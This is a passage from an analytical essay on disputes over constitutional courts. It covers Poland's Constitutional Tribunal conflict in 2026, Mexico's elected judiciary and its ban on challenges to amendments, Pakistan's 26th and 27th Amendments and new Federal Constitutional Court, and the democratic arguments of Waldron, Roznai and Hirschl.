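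The coalition decided to boycott the tribunal. It declined to elect judges when seats fell vacant, and it refused to recognise or publish the tribunal's rulings, arguing that it included unlawfully appointed judges. By December 2025 only nine of the 15 seats were filled, according to Notes from Poland (2026), and a full bench now needs 11 judges.

There are two serious objections to this policy. The first is in *The Rule of Law à la Carte*, by the conservative advocacy group ECLJ, which describes the government's refusal to publish rulings as systematic obstruction. PO had condemned Szydło for the same thing. It had better reasons for refusing than she did, since the tribunal of early 2016 was lawful and the later one had judges whom two European courts considered irregular. But the government also ignored rulings by panels with no such judge, and the European judgments do not obviously require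 that. The second objection is from Zbigniew Bogucki, chief of staff to Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki. He accused the coalition of leaving seats empty for more than a year to paralyse the tribunal, in a post reproduced in 300Polityka's *Bogucki* (2026). The six vacancies did give the coalition the chance to choose six judges at once.

The Venice Commission had advised a narrower course in December 2024. It warned against dismissing all the sitting judges but accepted that Poland could remove those whose seats were not vacant when the Sejm filled them. According to ČT24, it also wanted the government to publish the rulings of irregular panels, with a note on their legal status where necessary.

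### Six judges, two oaths

On 13 March 2026 the Sejm elected judges to all six empty seats. Nawrocki, who had taken office the previous August with PiS's support, invited only two of them, Magdalena Bentkowska and Dariusz Szostek, to the palace. They took their oaths on 1 April.

Bogucki's reasons were that only two seats had fallen vacant since Nawrocki became president and that two more judges would bring the tribunal to the 11 it needed for a full bench. The statute does not limit a president to vacancies from his own term or to the minimum for a full bench. Nawrocki's office also alleged serious flaws in the judges' election. But the Sejm had elected all six on the same day, so a flaw in the procedure should have counted against Bentkowska and Szostek as well. PiS suspended Krzysztof Szczucki, one of its deputies, who has a doctorate in law, after he agreed that a president who accepted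 two of the judges must accept the rest.

The other four were Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, Maciej Taborowski, Marcin Dziurda and Krystian Markiewicz, a judges' leader who had been the target of a smear operation linked to the PiS justice ministry. On 9 April they held their own ceremony in the Sejm. They invited Nawrocki, swore an oath addressed to him in front of a notary, and delivered the documents to his office. They then went to the tribunal. Its president since 2024, Bogdan Święczkowski, a former national prosecutor under PiS, congratulated all six on their election but gave cases only to the two whom Nawrocki had sworn in (Notes from Poland, 2026).

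The Sejm elected two more judges that year. Polskie Radio's *New Polish Constitutional Tribunal judge takes oath amid ongoing row* (2026) reports that Nawrocki swore in the first, the constitutional lawyer Sławomir Patyra, on 28 July. The second, Maciej Berek, had been a minister in Tusk's government until that summer. Nawrocki's office asked for proof that Berek had the required ten years of legal practice. In mid-October Berek took his oath in the Sejm as well, and Święczkowski kept him out too. Nominating someone who had just left the cabinet made it harder for the coalition to argue that the tribunal was politicised.

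### The tribunal reverses itself

In early February, more than a month before the Sejm voted, PiS deputies had already asked the tribunal whether the law could oblige a president to swear in everyone the Sejm elects. On 12 May, in K 3/26, the tribunal held that it could not.

The judges claimed to be following K 34/15 and said that, under its reasoning, the president's duty to receive judges' oaths was not absolute. They argued that the president, as guardian of the constitution under Article 126, must have time to check that his own act is lawful, and may refrain from receiving an oath in an "extraordinary, objective and unambiguous situation". Boy points out that the 2015 judges had clearly rejected any such discretion, but the 2026 judges read the ruling as leaving room for it. The 2026 judges also passed over Article 194, which deals with the election of the tribunal's judges, and relied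 on broad provisions about the presidency and the rule of law.

A better argument for the ruling than the tribunal's own is that a president who must swear in every judge the Sejm elects would have to help fill a seat that is already taken. Duda did this for three seats at a midnight ceremony in 2015, and it would have been much better if he had refused. Under K 34/15, the tribunal resolves doubts about whether a judge was validly elected, which is a sound answer only while the tribunal is independent.

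That argument does not help Nawrocki, because all six seats were empty in March 2026. The new test also lets the president decide when a situation is extraordinary. Boy suspects that the judges were giving him a power while they still had a majority. This is hard to prove, but it fits the timing, since each new judge from Tusk's coalition brought them closer to losing that majority.

The coalition ignored the ruling, as it had ignored others. It could cite an order the Strasbourg court had issued a week earlier, which required Poland to stop obstructing the four judges while the court considered their complaint. Nawrocki's office could cite the ruling, and it questioned whether the Strasbourg court had the authority to make such an order.

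The Venice Commission sided with the Sejm on the main point. Its *Opinion on the powers of the President* (2026), adopted in October, treats the president's part in the oath as ceremonial, according to TVN24's *Jest opinia Komisji Weneckiej w sprawie ślubowania sędziów Trybunału Konstytucyjnego* (2026). It says he should receive the oath promptly and should not claim a right to review the judge's election. If he refuses or delays, Poland should let the judge swear without him, provided that the judge uses the prescribed words, addresses the oath to the president and delivers it to him, and that someone properly verifies it. The four judges had done something very similar in April. But the commission was recommending what Poland should allow, and did not quite find that Polish law already allowed it. Nawrocki's spokesman replied that the commission only gives advice and that its opinions are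 not a source of law, according to RMF24's *Jest opinia Komisji Weneckiej w sprawie TK. Rzecznik prezydenta odpowiada*.

### The suspensions of 30 October

On the last Friday in October, Korwin-Piotrowska announced that she was in charge of the tribunal and had suspended Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, for a month. Police moved into the grounds and PiS politicians gathered outside. Nawrocki turned back from a trip to Senegal and called her move a seizure of a constitutional body by force. Fakti's *Head of Poland’s Constitutional Tribunal* reports that Święczkowski called it a coup d'état.

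Her stated reason was that the state budget for 2027 so far contained no money for the tribunal. The judges' general assembly has to adopt the tribunal's budget, but two attempts to convene the assembly had failed for lack of a quorum. She blamed Święczkowski for keeping out the judges who could have provided a quorum.

TVN24 describes the two legal steps she needed. The first was to take over the tribunal president's powers. A 2016 statute provides that if the president cannot authorise his deputy or another judge to exercise certain powers, the judge with the longest total service exercises them. Korwin-Piotrowska reasoned that the rule applied because Święczkowski would never start proceedings against himself or authorise a colleague to do it. She had joined the tribunal only that year, but the statute counts earlier service, and she had begun her judicial training in 1995.

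The second step was to find a power to suspend him. The statute on the tribunal's judges has no rule for misconduct by its president. It refers unregulated matters to the Supreme Court's statute, which in turn leads to the statute on ordinary courts. Article 130 of the ordinary courts statute allows a court's president to suspend a judge for up to a month when the dignity of the court requires it. If the judge is himself a court president, the minister of justice decides. Since a minister cannot supervise the Constitutional Tribunal, Korwin-Piotrowska concluded that the power must be hers.

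Polish lawyers disagreed about this. Maciej Gutowski of the university in Poznań objected that the longest-serving judge takes over when the presidency is vacant, and that she had created the vacancy herself. Mateusz Radajewski drew the opposite conclusion from Article 130, arguing that if the minister cannot use it against the tribunal's president, nobody can. In Rzeczpospolita's *„Prawo nie zna takiej konstrukcji”. Prawnicy o odsunięciu prezesa Trybunału Konstytucyjnego*, Jacek Zaleśny of the University of Warsaw argued that only the general assembly may suspend the president. Jerzy Stępień, a former president of the tribunal, thought there might be a formal basis for her order but wanted to study it further.

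Her best defenders relied less on the statutes. Biernat, the vice-president whom PiS had pushed aside in 2016, spoke of a constitutional state of necessity, in which officials must use unconventional means. Święczkowski had kept out lawfully elected judges for months and, Biernat added, had ignored the statutory order for assigning judges to cases. Under the normal rules, nobody could discipline him without an assembly, which he could prevent. This is a gap in the law, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee made a similar argument about impeaching President Sulyok. But Gutowski is right that necessity is a soft justification, because a future majority could also find a senior judge who thinks the tribunal has stopped working and a minister willing to send the police.

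### Eight judges or ten

Eight judges came to the assembly that Korwin-Piotrowska called for 3 November, all of them elected by the Sejm that year. The statute requires two-thirds of the "total number" of the tribunal's judges to be present. The constitution sets that number at 15, so the quorum is ten.

Korwin-Piotrowska reached a lower figure by leaving out three people, according to Radio PIK's *Trybunał Konstytucyjny obradował w ośmioosobowym składzie. Spór nie jest zażegnany*. Święczkowski and Sochański could not attend because she had suspended them. She did not consider the third, Jarosław Wyrembak, a judge, because he had taken over the seat of a double. That left 12, and two-thirds of 12 is eight.

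| Whom the count includes | Judges | Quorum |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 seats | 15 | 10 |
| Everyone except Wyrembak | 14 | 10 |
| Everyone except the two suspended judges | 13 | 9 |
| Everyone except all three | 12 | 8 |

She therefore needed all three exclusions. If Wyrembak had counted, or if either suspension had been invalid, the assembly would have been at least one judge short. The case for excluding Wyrembak is strong after Xero Flor, but the dispute was over whether the suspensions were valid.

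Patyra defended the lower figure by noting that earlier statutes specified ten judges, while this one uses a fraction. That supports the lower figure a little, but "total number" still reads more naturally as the 15 in the constitution. Bentkowska raised the further problem that the statute requires the tribunal's president to be present. Berek answered that this only proved how defective the statute was, according to Interia's *Zgromadzenie zwołane przez Korwin-Piotrowską w TK. Stwierdzono kworum*. All eight then voted that they had a quorum.

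Święczkowski recognised ten judges, including Bentkowska, Szostek and Patyra, and an assembly under his rules needed all ten. PiS had put Rzepliński in a similar position in 2016, when it required 13 judges and the tribunal had twelve.

### After the assembly

The eight adopted a budget and drew lots for the panels that would review the suspensions. Święczkowski called the gathering a social meeting with no legal effect, and he and Sochański appealed to the Supreme Court. On 6 November the court declined the case and sent it to the tribunal. Rzeczpospolita's *Święczkowski i Sochański jednak nie zawieszeni* (2026) reports that the court reversed that decision four days later and that its disciplinary chamber then annulled both of Korwin-Piotrowska's orders. The annulment left the conflict largely unresolved because the government disputes the status of many Supreme Court judges appointed during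 the PiS years.

Korwin-Piotrowska and her colleagues carried on, and in mid-November the assembly lifted Święczkowski's immunity in three resolutions. TVN24's *Anna Korwin-Piotrowska zwołała kolejne zgromadzenie sędziów TK. Chodzi o immunitet Bogdana Święczkowskiego* describes them. Two concern his years as national prosecutor and include a claim that he read and disclosed material covered by lawyers' professional secrecy in a matter connected with the Pegasus spyware. The third covers his refusal to seat the new judges and an allegation that he pushed Berek out of the judges' corridor.

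On 26 November the tribunal's disciplinary court suspended Święczkowski for twelve months. According to Infobae's *Crisis política en Polonia* (2026), Bentkowska, Markiewicz and Taborowski decided the case, and Stanisław Piotrowicz, who had been chosen by lot as disciplinary spokesman, stayed away. Bentkowska's reasons included Święczkowski's refusal to let five judges sit. Markiewicz and Taborowski were two of those five, so they ruled on a case that partly concerned his treatment of them.

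This was an avoidable mistake. Korwin-Piotrowska said she would ask to leave the panel on Sochański because she had signed the order against him. If all five excluded judges had withdrawn too, Bentkowska, Szostek and Patyra would still have been available. Nawrocki had sworn in all three, and even Święczkowski accepted them as judges. A suspension from that panel would still have rested on a doubtful assembly, but the judges imposing it would not have been victims in the case.

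In early December Korwin-Piotrowska was running the tribunal from its building and publishing orders on its website, while Święczkowski called everything she did usurpation. She has called another assembly for 17 December to consider a further request to lift his immunity. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, says a Rule of Law Act, which covers how courts are organised and judges are appointed, already offers a lasting solution. The act still needs the signature of Nawrocki, whose term runs until 2030.

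## Mexico and Pakistan: amendments that forbid courts to review amendments

Polish politicians spent a decade fighting over a court because none of them had the votes to amend the constitution. Governing coalitions in Mexico and Pakistan had the votes and used them against the courts that might have reviewed their amendments. Mexico's Congress voted to replace judges with elected ones and then barred court challenges to constitutional amendments. Pakistan's constitution already contained such a bar, but the Supreme Court refused to accept it in 2015. In 2025 Parliament moved constitutional cases to a new court whose first judges the government chose.

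### Mexico decides to elect its judges

Mexico's constitution has no unamendable provision. An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each chamber of Congress and the approval of most state legislatures. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador's Morena party had lost several important cases in the Supreme Court, and in February 2024 he proposed that voters elect every judge in the country. That June his ally Claudia Sheinbaum won the presidency with about 60 per cent of the vote. Morena and its partners won 364 of the 500 seats in the lower house with about 55 per cent of the vote. In the Senate they were one vote short of two-thirds until an opposition senator changed sides, and the amendment passed there in September by 86 votes to 41.

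The amendment cut the Supreme Court from eleven justices to nine and ended the terms of all sitting justices in 2025. The Senate had chosen justices from lists of three names drawn up by the president. Under the amendment, voters would elect the whole court and about half of the other federal judges in June 2025, and the remaining federal judges in 2027. Committees named by the president, Congress and the Supreme Court would screen the candidates. The amendment also created an elected tribunal to discipline judges, and nobody could appeal its decisions.

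Opposition parties asked the Supreme Court to annul the reform. Congress and the states then passed a second amendment, which came into force days before the court was due to vote. This amendment made every legal challenge to a constitutional amendment inadmissible, including amparo, the lawsuit people in Mexico use to protect their individual rights. A transitional clause applied the ban to pending cases.

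### Seven votes when eight were needed

The justices had little precedent for annulling an amendment. In *Assessing Constitutional Amendment*, a study finished before the reform, Pou Giménez describes a court that had no theory of implied limits on amendment and did not even check whether Congress had followed the amendment procedure. Pou Giménez adds that such a theory would be hard to develop in Mexico, because a century of piecemeal changes has left the constitution incoherent. A Mexican judge who wanted to apply India's basic structure doctrine would first have to show that the Mexican constitution has a basic structure.

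Justice Juan Luis González Alcántara tried to do so in a draft judgment. He started from Article 40, which makes Mexico a representative, democratic and federal republic. He reasoned that Congress and the states have only a delegated power to amend, and cannot use it to destroy the principles that define the republic. He counted judicial independence among these principles, and thought that removing the country's judges wholesale and making their successors run for office would violate it.

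González Alcántara's draft proposed a compromise that kept elections for the top of the judiciary, including his own court, but cancelled them for lower judges. He also objected to a rule that let judges in organised crime cases work anonymously, according to The Star's *Mexico Supreme Court fails to block some elements of judicial reform* (2024). By leaving the justices' seats open to election, he made it harder to accuse them of protecting their jobs. But he did not explain very well why elections threaten independence in a district court and not in the Supreme Court, where the political stakes are higher.

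On 5 November 2024, seven of the eleven justices supported the draft, one fewer than the court needed to annul a rule. Three of the other four, Lenia Batres, Yasmín Esquivel and Loretta Ortiz, usually sided with the government. According to the left-wing outlet Peoples Dispatch, they argued that only Congress can change the constitution, so a court cannot undo an amendment once it is part of the text.

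Alberto Pérez Dayán, whom colleagues had expected to support annulment, cast the deciding vote, according to San Miguel Times' *Triumph of the Judicial Reform thanks to one Minister’s vote*. He disliked the reform but held that the constitution allowed the court to review laws, not the constitution itself, and that claiming such a power would answer one folly with another. He could have made the same argument before Congress passed the ban on challenges, so his vote does not show that the ban worked.

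Chief Justice Norma Piña then tried to lower the threshold to six votes. She had a textual argument, because the September amendment had replaced the eight-vote rule with a six-vote rule. Dillon (2024) complained in *SCJN Closes Judicial Reform Debate in Morena’s Favor* that the court had demanded eight votes although the constitution required only six. But Congress had set the six-vote threshold for a court of nine justices, and the court would have had to apply the amendment to annul it. The justices kept the threshold at eight, which ended the case.

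The court stressed that it had rejected the parties' challenges without ruling on the reform's validity, according to Newsday (2024), so it also never decided whether the October ban was valid. Lorenzo Córdova, a former head of the electoral institute, accused the justices of giving up. He wrote in a column reproduced in the court's press digest, SCJN (2024), that bodies created by the constitution could now change it as they pleased.

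### The elections of June 2025

Mexicans elected judges for the first time on 1 June 2025. About 13 per cent of registered voters took part, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the presidential election a year earlier. The opposition had urged a boycott, but the ballot was also difficult to use. Voters had to choose nine justices from 64 candidates, most of whom they had never heard of, and fill in further ballots for lower courts. Parties could not campaign or put their names beside candidates.

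Many voters received printed lists of the candidate numbers to write down, called *acordeones*, a Mexican term for exam cheat sheets. All nine winners of Supreme Court seats were on widely circulated lists. Morena denied organising them. Several electoral officials and judges thought the lists had compromised the result, but narrow majorities in the electoral institute and the electoral tribunal upheld it.

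In an election with so few voters and no party labels, a group that can distribute a list of candidates and bring people to the polls has a large advantage. Morena was the only party with the organisation to do that in most of the country. The screening committees had already narrowed the field. The judiciary's committee had stopped work during a dispute over court orders suspending the process, and the Senate took over its part.

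Batres, Esquivel and Ortiz kept their seats. The new justices included María Estela Ríos, who had been López Obrador's legal adviser during his presidency. Hugo Aguilar, a Mixtec lawyer from the government's institute for indigenous peoples, won the most votes and became the court's president when the new justices took office that September. His election made indigenous Mexicans more prominent on the court than they had usually been under the old system. But the government's opponents could not count any of the nine justices as an ally.

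The new justices have less power over amendments than their predecessors claimed. The constitution now requires them to dismiss any challenge to an amendment, whether it concerns the content or the way Congress passed it. Three of the nine took the view in 2024 that courts cannot undo amendments, so two more votes would make a majority for dismissing such a challenge even without the ban.

### Pakistan's old ban and the ruling of 2015

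General Zia-ul-Haq's military government added Pakistan's ban in 1985. Article 239(5) forbids anyone to question an amendment in court "on any ground whatsoever", and the next clause declares Parliament's amending power unlimited. The wording closely follows two clauses of India's 42nd Amendment that the Indian Supreme Court had struck down five years earlier.

Pakistan's Supreme Court considered the ban in *District Bar Association, Rawalpindi v. Federation of Pakistan*. In December 2014 Taliban gunmen had killed about 150 people, most of them children, at a school in Peshawar. Parliament responded with the 21st Amendment, which let military courts try civilians accused of terrorism. Lawyers challenged it together with the 18th Amendment, which had given members of parliament a role in appointing judges.

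All 17 judges heard the case, and on 5 August 2015 thirteen of them claimed the power to review the content of amendments. Mir notes in *Saying not what the Constitution is ... but what it should be* that no majority of the court had done so before. Justice Azmat Saeed reasoned that certain provisions give the constitution its "inherent integrity and scheme", and that Parliament may not repeal or substantially alter these "salient features". Pakistani courts had long held that a ban on review does not protect an act that someone had no power to perform. On that view, Article 239(5) would not stop courts from reviewing an amendment that destroyed a salient feature.

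The court nevertheless upheld the 21st Amendment by eleven votes to six. According to the conclusions reproduced by Global Military Justice Reform (2015), the main reasons were that military courts already existed, that the amendment extended them to a defined class of cases connected with national defence, and that the ordinary courts could review the decision to send someone to a military court. In *District Bar Association, Rawalpindi v. Federation of Pakistan*, Modi (2019) compares the ruling with *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the US Supreme Court let the government win and established its own power to review statutes. Because the government won in both cases, it had little reason to attack the court's reasoning.

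Justices Khosa and Saqib Nisar were among the judges who rejected the doctrine. Khosa thought it unwise for judges to define what nobody may change, and Nisar described India's experience as unchecked judicial power, according to Courting The Law's *Revisiting District Bar Association v The Federation of Pakistan*. The judges' list of features gave their objections some support because it included the parliamentary form of government. Bin Haris (2015), in *Judicial Review of Constitutional Amendments*, considers that feature far too narrow, since a country can be democratic with a directly elected president.

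### The 26th Amendment and the bench it created

Pakistan's 26th Amendment passed overnight in October 2024. Previously, the most senior judge automatically became Chief Justice. Under the amendment, a parliamentary committee chooses from the three most senior judges, for a three-year term. The committee chose Yahya Afridi, who ranked third, over Mansoor Ali Shah, who was next in line. Indira Gandhi's government also passed over the next in line in India in 1973, but it had to break with custom to do so.

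The amendment also reserved constitutional cases for special benches of the Supreme Court. The Judicial Commission, which appoints judges, would select the members of these benches. Judges had controlled the commission, but after the amendment they held only five of its thirteen places, according to *Shifting the Scales* (Zainab Malik, 2025). Politicians and their nominees could therefore decide which judges heard challenges to the government.

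The government needed opposition votes to pass the amendment. PTI, the party of the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan, alleged that seven of its members of parliament had been abducted to secure those votes. A smaller party said that two of its senators had voted under coercion. According to The Standard, Law Minister Azam Nazeer Tarar replied that Article 239(5) prevented any court from hearing a challenge.

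Petitions reached the Supreme Court anyway, and at the end of October 2024 Justices Shah and Munib Akhtar directed that all its judges should hear them. The registrar did not list them for a full-court hearing. A year later, 37 petitions were before an eight-member constitutional bench led by Aminuddin Khan, according to Pakistan Today's *‘Challenges to 26th Amend’* (2025). The challengers wanted the full court to decide because the amendment they were attacking had created the bench. Justice Musarrat Hilali asked whether the judges would have to suspend the amendment before they could send the case to the full court. Khan asked whether the challengers wanted to give power to judges who lacked it under the law.

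He was right that the amendment gave them no such power. But its validity was the question before him, and his answer assumed it.

In July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that PTI was entitled to a share of the parliamentary seats reserved for women and religious minorities. In June 2025 a constitutional bench, again led by Khan, reversed that ruling. The seats went to other parties, giving the coalition a two-thirds majority in the National Assembly, the lower house, where it no longer needed opposition votes.

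### The 27th Amendment

Tarar introduced the 27th Amendment on 8 November 2025, and President Asif Ali Zardari signed it on 13 November. Many members of parliament said they had not seen the full draft before the government introduced it. In the Senate, the government again relied on defectors to reach a two-thirds majority.

The amendment created a Federal Constitutional Court with exclusive authority to interpret the constitution and enforce fundamental rights, and transferred all pending cases of that kind to it. The president appointed its chief justice and first judges on the prime minister's advice, with no criteria for choosing them. The Judicial Commission appoints later judges. Judges of the new court retire at 68, three years later than Supreme Court judges, which gives judges a reason to want promotion to it. High court judges can now be moved to another province against their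 will, and a judge who refuses may have to retire. The amendment also gave the president and the most senior military officers lifelong immunity from prosecution.

Shah and another Supreme Court judge, Athar Minallah, resigned in protest, as did Shams Mehmood Mirza of the Lahore High Court. Within hours of the first resignations, Zardari swore in Aminuddin Khan as the new court's chief justice, according to JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025). The resignations embarrassed the government, but they also removed from the Supreme Court two judges who would probably have opposed the amendment.

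### Where the challengers could go

In November, four judges of the Islamabad High Court tried to challenge the 27th Amendment in the Supreme Court. The court's office refused to accept their petition and told their lawyer that the new Federal Constitutional Court now handled constitutional matters (The News' *SC declines 4 IHC judges petition challenging 27th Amendment*). A lawyer did ask the new court to strike down the amendment that created it (Dawn's *Federal Constitutional Court moved against law that created it*), a ruling that would have abolished its judges' own jobs.

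Other lawyers challenged the amendment in the high courts. In the High Court of Sindh's *Barrister Ali Tahir versus FOP and others* (2025), the petitioner challenged both the amendment and the new judges' right to hold office. The court dismissed the second claim, reasoning that the judges held their posts under the amendment and there was no separate case against them while it stood. It did not decide whether the amendment was valid, and gave the petitioner ten days to file a new petition without the judges' names. In Lahore, the petitioners had failed to name the Islamic Republic of Pakistan as a party, and three judges let them redraft their papers (Business Recorder's *27th Constitutional Amendment*).

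In February 2026 two judges of the Federal Constitutional Court said in a sales tax case that only their court could strike down laws or interpret the constitution (The News' *Striking down laws, interpreting Constitution solely FCC domain* (2026)). The Supreme Court under Afridi accepted this division of work and described the two as "coordinate courts", neither above the other (Geo News' *SC, FCC have distinct jurisdictions, neither is subordinate, rules Supreme Court*).

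Shabbar Raza Rizvi, a retired judge who had argued against the 26th Amendment the year before, petitioned the Supreme Court again in August 2026. He contended that a constituent assembly had made it the country's highest court in 1973, and that an ordinary parliament could not undo this. Express News (2026) reported that the registrar's office also refused his petition. The 27th Amendment was still in force that November.

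### Can a ban on review protect itself?

Suppose a parliament passes an amendment that dismisses the Supreme Court's judges and forbids courts to review amendments, and somebody asks those judges to annul all of it. The judges can examine both parts if they apply the old constitution, but must turn the case away if they apply the amended one. But the ban is part of the constitution only if it is valid, which the challenger denies. Judges who turn the case away because of the ban have therefore decided in its favour, even if they say they are refusing to decide.

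Judges who want to annul the ban face the opposite difficulty, because they need the jurisdiction that it takes from them. They can argue, as in Minerva Mills, that a limited power cannot remove its own limits, or, as Bragyova did in Hungary, that the earlier constitution governs the review. Both arguments are sound if the amending power was limited to begin with, but they will not persuade a judge who thinks it was not.

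That judge has a respectable position. Courting The Law's *A Case Against Judicial Review of Constitutional Amendments?* makes the same argument, that once Parliament has followed the prescribed procedure, the amendment is part of the constitution, and courts have nothing outside the constitution to test it against. But the argument depends on the procedure. If only 60 per cent of members had voted for the ban, or soldiers had held some of them at gunpoint, it would not have become part of the constitution, and somebody has to be able to check whether the procedure was followed. Article 239(5), read literally, would protect even a forged amendment. Hungary's 2013 restriction is easier to defend than the bans in Mexico and Pakistan because it left procedural review in place.

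In practice, much depends on who receives the petition. In 2015, thirteen judges declared that Article 239(5) did not bind them completely, and no later bench of equal size overruled them. But the government did not have to win that argument, because it could change which judges would hear the next case. Court officials turned away the four Islamabad judges and Rizvi.

Every judge available to hear these cases had an interest in the outcome. The Mexican justices stood to lose their seats under the reform they reviewed, and Pakistan's Supreme Court stood to regain its powers if it annulled the 27th Amendment. The judges of the new Pakistani court had more at stake, since annulment would have ended their positions, and they owed those positions to one party in the case. If someone with an interest has to decide, judges appointed before the dispute are the safer choice.

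### Popular mandates and unaccountable judges

Sheinbaum argued that the court had no authority to review the reform. Ricardo Monreal, her party's leader in the lower house, called the draft judgment an invasion of the legislature's powers, according to a statement from the Cámara de Diputados. They had a better claim to a popular mandate than most governments that attack courts. López Obrador had proposed judicial elections months before the vote and had asked voters for the majority needed to enact them. Mexican judges had also given many jobs to relatives, and few Mexicans trusted them to punish crime.

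But a vote for a president and a Congress is weak evidence of support for every part of their programme, and the coalition's share of the seats far exceeded its share of the vote. The mandate argument also does not support the October amendment. Voters who wanted to elect their judges had no obvious reason to want to stop those judges from reviewing amendments, including any that cancelled future elections.

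Pakistan's coalition had a weaker claim to a mandate, since its opponents disputed the 2024 election and a court ruling had given it part of its majority. Its complaint about judges was stronger. The Supreme Court had approved military coups and removed two elected prime ministers within five years, and chief justices had picked benches likely to agree with them. In 2006 the two largest parties had agreed in the Charter of Democracy to create a constitutional court. The government also cited the Supreme Court's backlog of 56,169 cases. Critics replied that the lower courts had a backlog of about 2.3 million, which a new court at the top would not reduce.

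The new court's rules have weakened the case for it. They let its chief justice choose the judges for each case and enlarge a bench at any stage, according to *FCC puts CJ in charge of bench formation* (Hasnaat Malik, 2026). In 2023, Parliament had taken the power to choose benches from the Supreme Court's chief justice and given it to a committee of three judges. Khan, who now heads the new court, supported that change, but his own court has no such committee. In October 2026 it had seven empty seats and more than 23,000 pending cases.

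The following month Bilawal Bhutto Zardari, who leads the Pakistan People's Party and had campaigned for the new court, said the coalition had passed the 27th Amendment by "brute majority" and without consensus. He asked whether a constitutional court could work if only the government trusted it. Hasnaat Malik (2026) collected lawyers' reactions in *Bilawal's speech raises more questions about FCC*. Several welcomed the speech, and one of them, Asad Rahim Khan, asked whether the party would give back the reserved seats.

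## The democratic case against judges who police amendments

Mexico's governing party argued that judges had no right to overrule a Congress that had followed the amendment procedure. The party had an interest in this argument, but philosophers with nothing to gain have made a similar one. Their argument applies to courts that admirers of judicial review want to defend.

### A court with no superior

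When a court strikes down a statute, the court's defenders can tell the losing side to amend the constitution. Americans did this after the Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and the Sixteenth Amendment authorised one in 1913. The power to amend answers much of the complaint about unelected judges, because their view prevails only until enough people reject it. If the court can annul the amendment too, its critics have no lawful way to overrule it short of making a new constitution.

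The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the best-known argument against letting judges overrule elected legislators. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), he imagines a society with working elections and courts, where most people care about rights but disagree in good faith about what those rights require, for example on abortion or hate speech. Someone has to settle these disagreements for everyone, and Waldron thinks the procedure should give each person an equal say. An elected legislature roughly meets that standard, but a court leaves the decision to a few unelected judges.

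Judges also disagree, and they settle their disagreements by voting. Sending a question to a court therefore replaces a majority of voters' representatives with a majority of judges. The Indian Supreme Court adopted the basic structure doctrine by seven votes to six, in a country of almost 600 million people.

Waldron was writing about judicial review of ordinary laws, but his argument is stronger against review of amendments. A court reviewing a statute can say that it is enforcing a text adopted by a broader majority than the one that passed the statute. An amendment usually has broad majority support itself, and where the limit on amendments is unwritten, the judges have no text to cite.

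Critics also accuse judges of giving themselves this power. Tommasini estimates that about two-thirds of the courts that can review amendments claimed the power without explicit constitutional authority, though the figure is preliminary and combines different situations. It includes Germany, where the constitution states the limit on amendments and judges inferred only that they could enforce it, and India, where judges supplied the limit as well.

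But Tommasini's account of how courts in India, Colombia and Malaysia acquired the power to review amendments supports the critics. Judges tended to claim it when politicians could not easily retaliate, when the case was minor, or when they ruled for the government. This caution helped the courts survive, but it also made a large transfer of power easy for voters to miss.

Waldron assumes that elections and legislatures work reasonably well, so his argument has little force against a court that resists a government that jails its opponents, as Indira Gandhi's did in 1975. It has much more force against the Colombian ruling that protected competitive examinations for civil servants, since Colombians could have voted out the politicians responsible. But somebody must decide when democracy has stopped working, and judges who want to annul an amendment have a reason to say that it has.

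### Roznai's reply: a delegate cannot destroy the constitution

Yaniv Roznai gives the fullest reply in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017). He distinguishes constituent power from amending power and argues that parliament holds the amending power as a trustee for the people. On this view, a court that annuls a destructive amendment is enforcing the terms of the trust, and the people can still override the court by making a new constitution.

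Roznai argues that judges should review an amendment more lightly the more inclusive its procedure is. Some procedures come close to constitution-making because they involve an elected convention, long public debate and a referendum, while others let one party's legislators act alone. In general, he would have judges intervene only when an amendment abandons a fundamental principle.

Roznai's sliding scale would change some results. Hungary's Fourth Amendment needed only the governing parties' votes in a single chamber, so judges should have examined it closely. India's appointments commission had support from all sides, so the 2015 ruling against it looks hard to justify. Álvaro Uribe's third-term referendum would have involved millions of voters, but illegal money had helped put it on the agenda. Judges applying the scale would have to look at how people actually took part as well as the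 formal steps.

### Who speaks for the people?

The delegation theory assumes that the people made the constitution and gave parliament limited authority, but in many countries they did not. West German voters never approved the Basic Law. Provincial legislators chose most of India's constituent assembly, and only a minority of Indian adults had been able to vote for those legislators. India's later parliaments, elected by universal suffrage, had a better claim to speak for the people than the assembly whose work the judges were protecting.

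Roznai can answer that a constitution gains authority over time, as people live under it and rely on it. That is plausible for Germany. But if acceptance can give authority to a constitution the people did not make, it could do the same for an amendment they have lived with for decades.

Another problem is that the people cannot appear in court. Judges infer from the constitution's text and history what the people would have wanted, then use that inference to overrule the people's elected representatives. The legal theorist Joel Colón-Ríos argues that limits on amendment are acceptable only if citizens have a workable way to call a constituent assembly. This would give the people the final say, but as opponents of Colombia's recent proposal pointed out, a president can also use an assembly to escape every limit at once.

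A constitution can require the approval of 67 per cent of legislators for an amendment if 51 per cent is too few. Critics also see little reason why a bare majority of judges, such as seven out of thirteen, should be able to strike down an amendment that has met this higher threshold.

The best answer is that a supermajority matters because it normally requires the consent of opponents. Fidesz held two-thirds of the seats alone, so it did not need that consent. Judges should therefore give much more weight to an amendment that several rival parties supported freely than to one that a single party passed alone. Broadly supported amendments can still do harm, since parties can agree to exclude newcomers or to oppress an unpopular minority. But this approach would leave far fewer cases in which judges could claim to know better than everyone else.

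### Hirschl: courts as a refuge for elites

The political scientist Ran Hirschl focuses more on why politicians give judges such power than on whether judges should have it. In *Towards Juristocracy* (2004), he argues that elites strengthen courts when they fear losing elections, an explanation he calls the hegemonic preservation thesis. They expect the judges, who often come from similar backgrounds, to protect their interests after they lose control of parliament. Business groups that want secure property, and judges who want more influence, support them.

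Hirschl based the thesis on four countries, of which South Africa gives it the most support. The National Party governed for decades without a bill of rights and became interested in one in the 1980s, when white minority rule began to look doomed. The constitution negotiated in the 1990s let courts strike down laws passed by the new majority.

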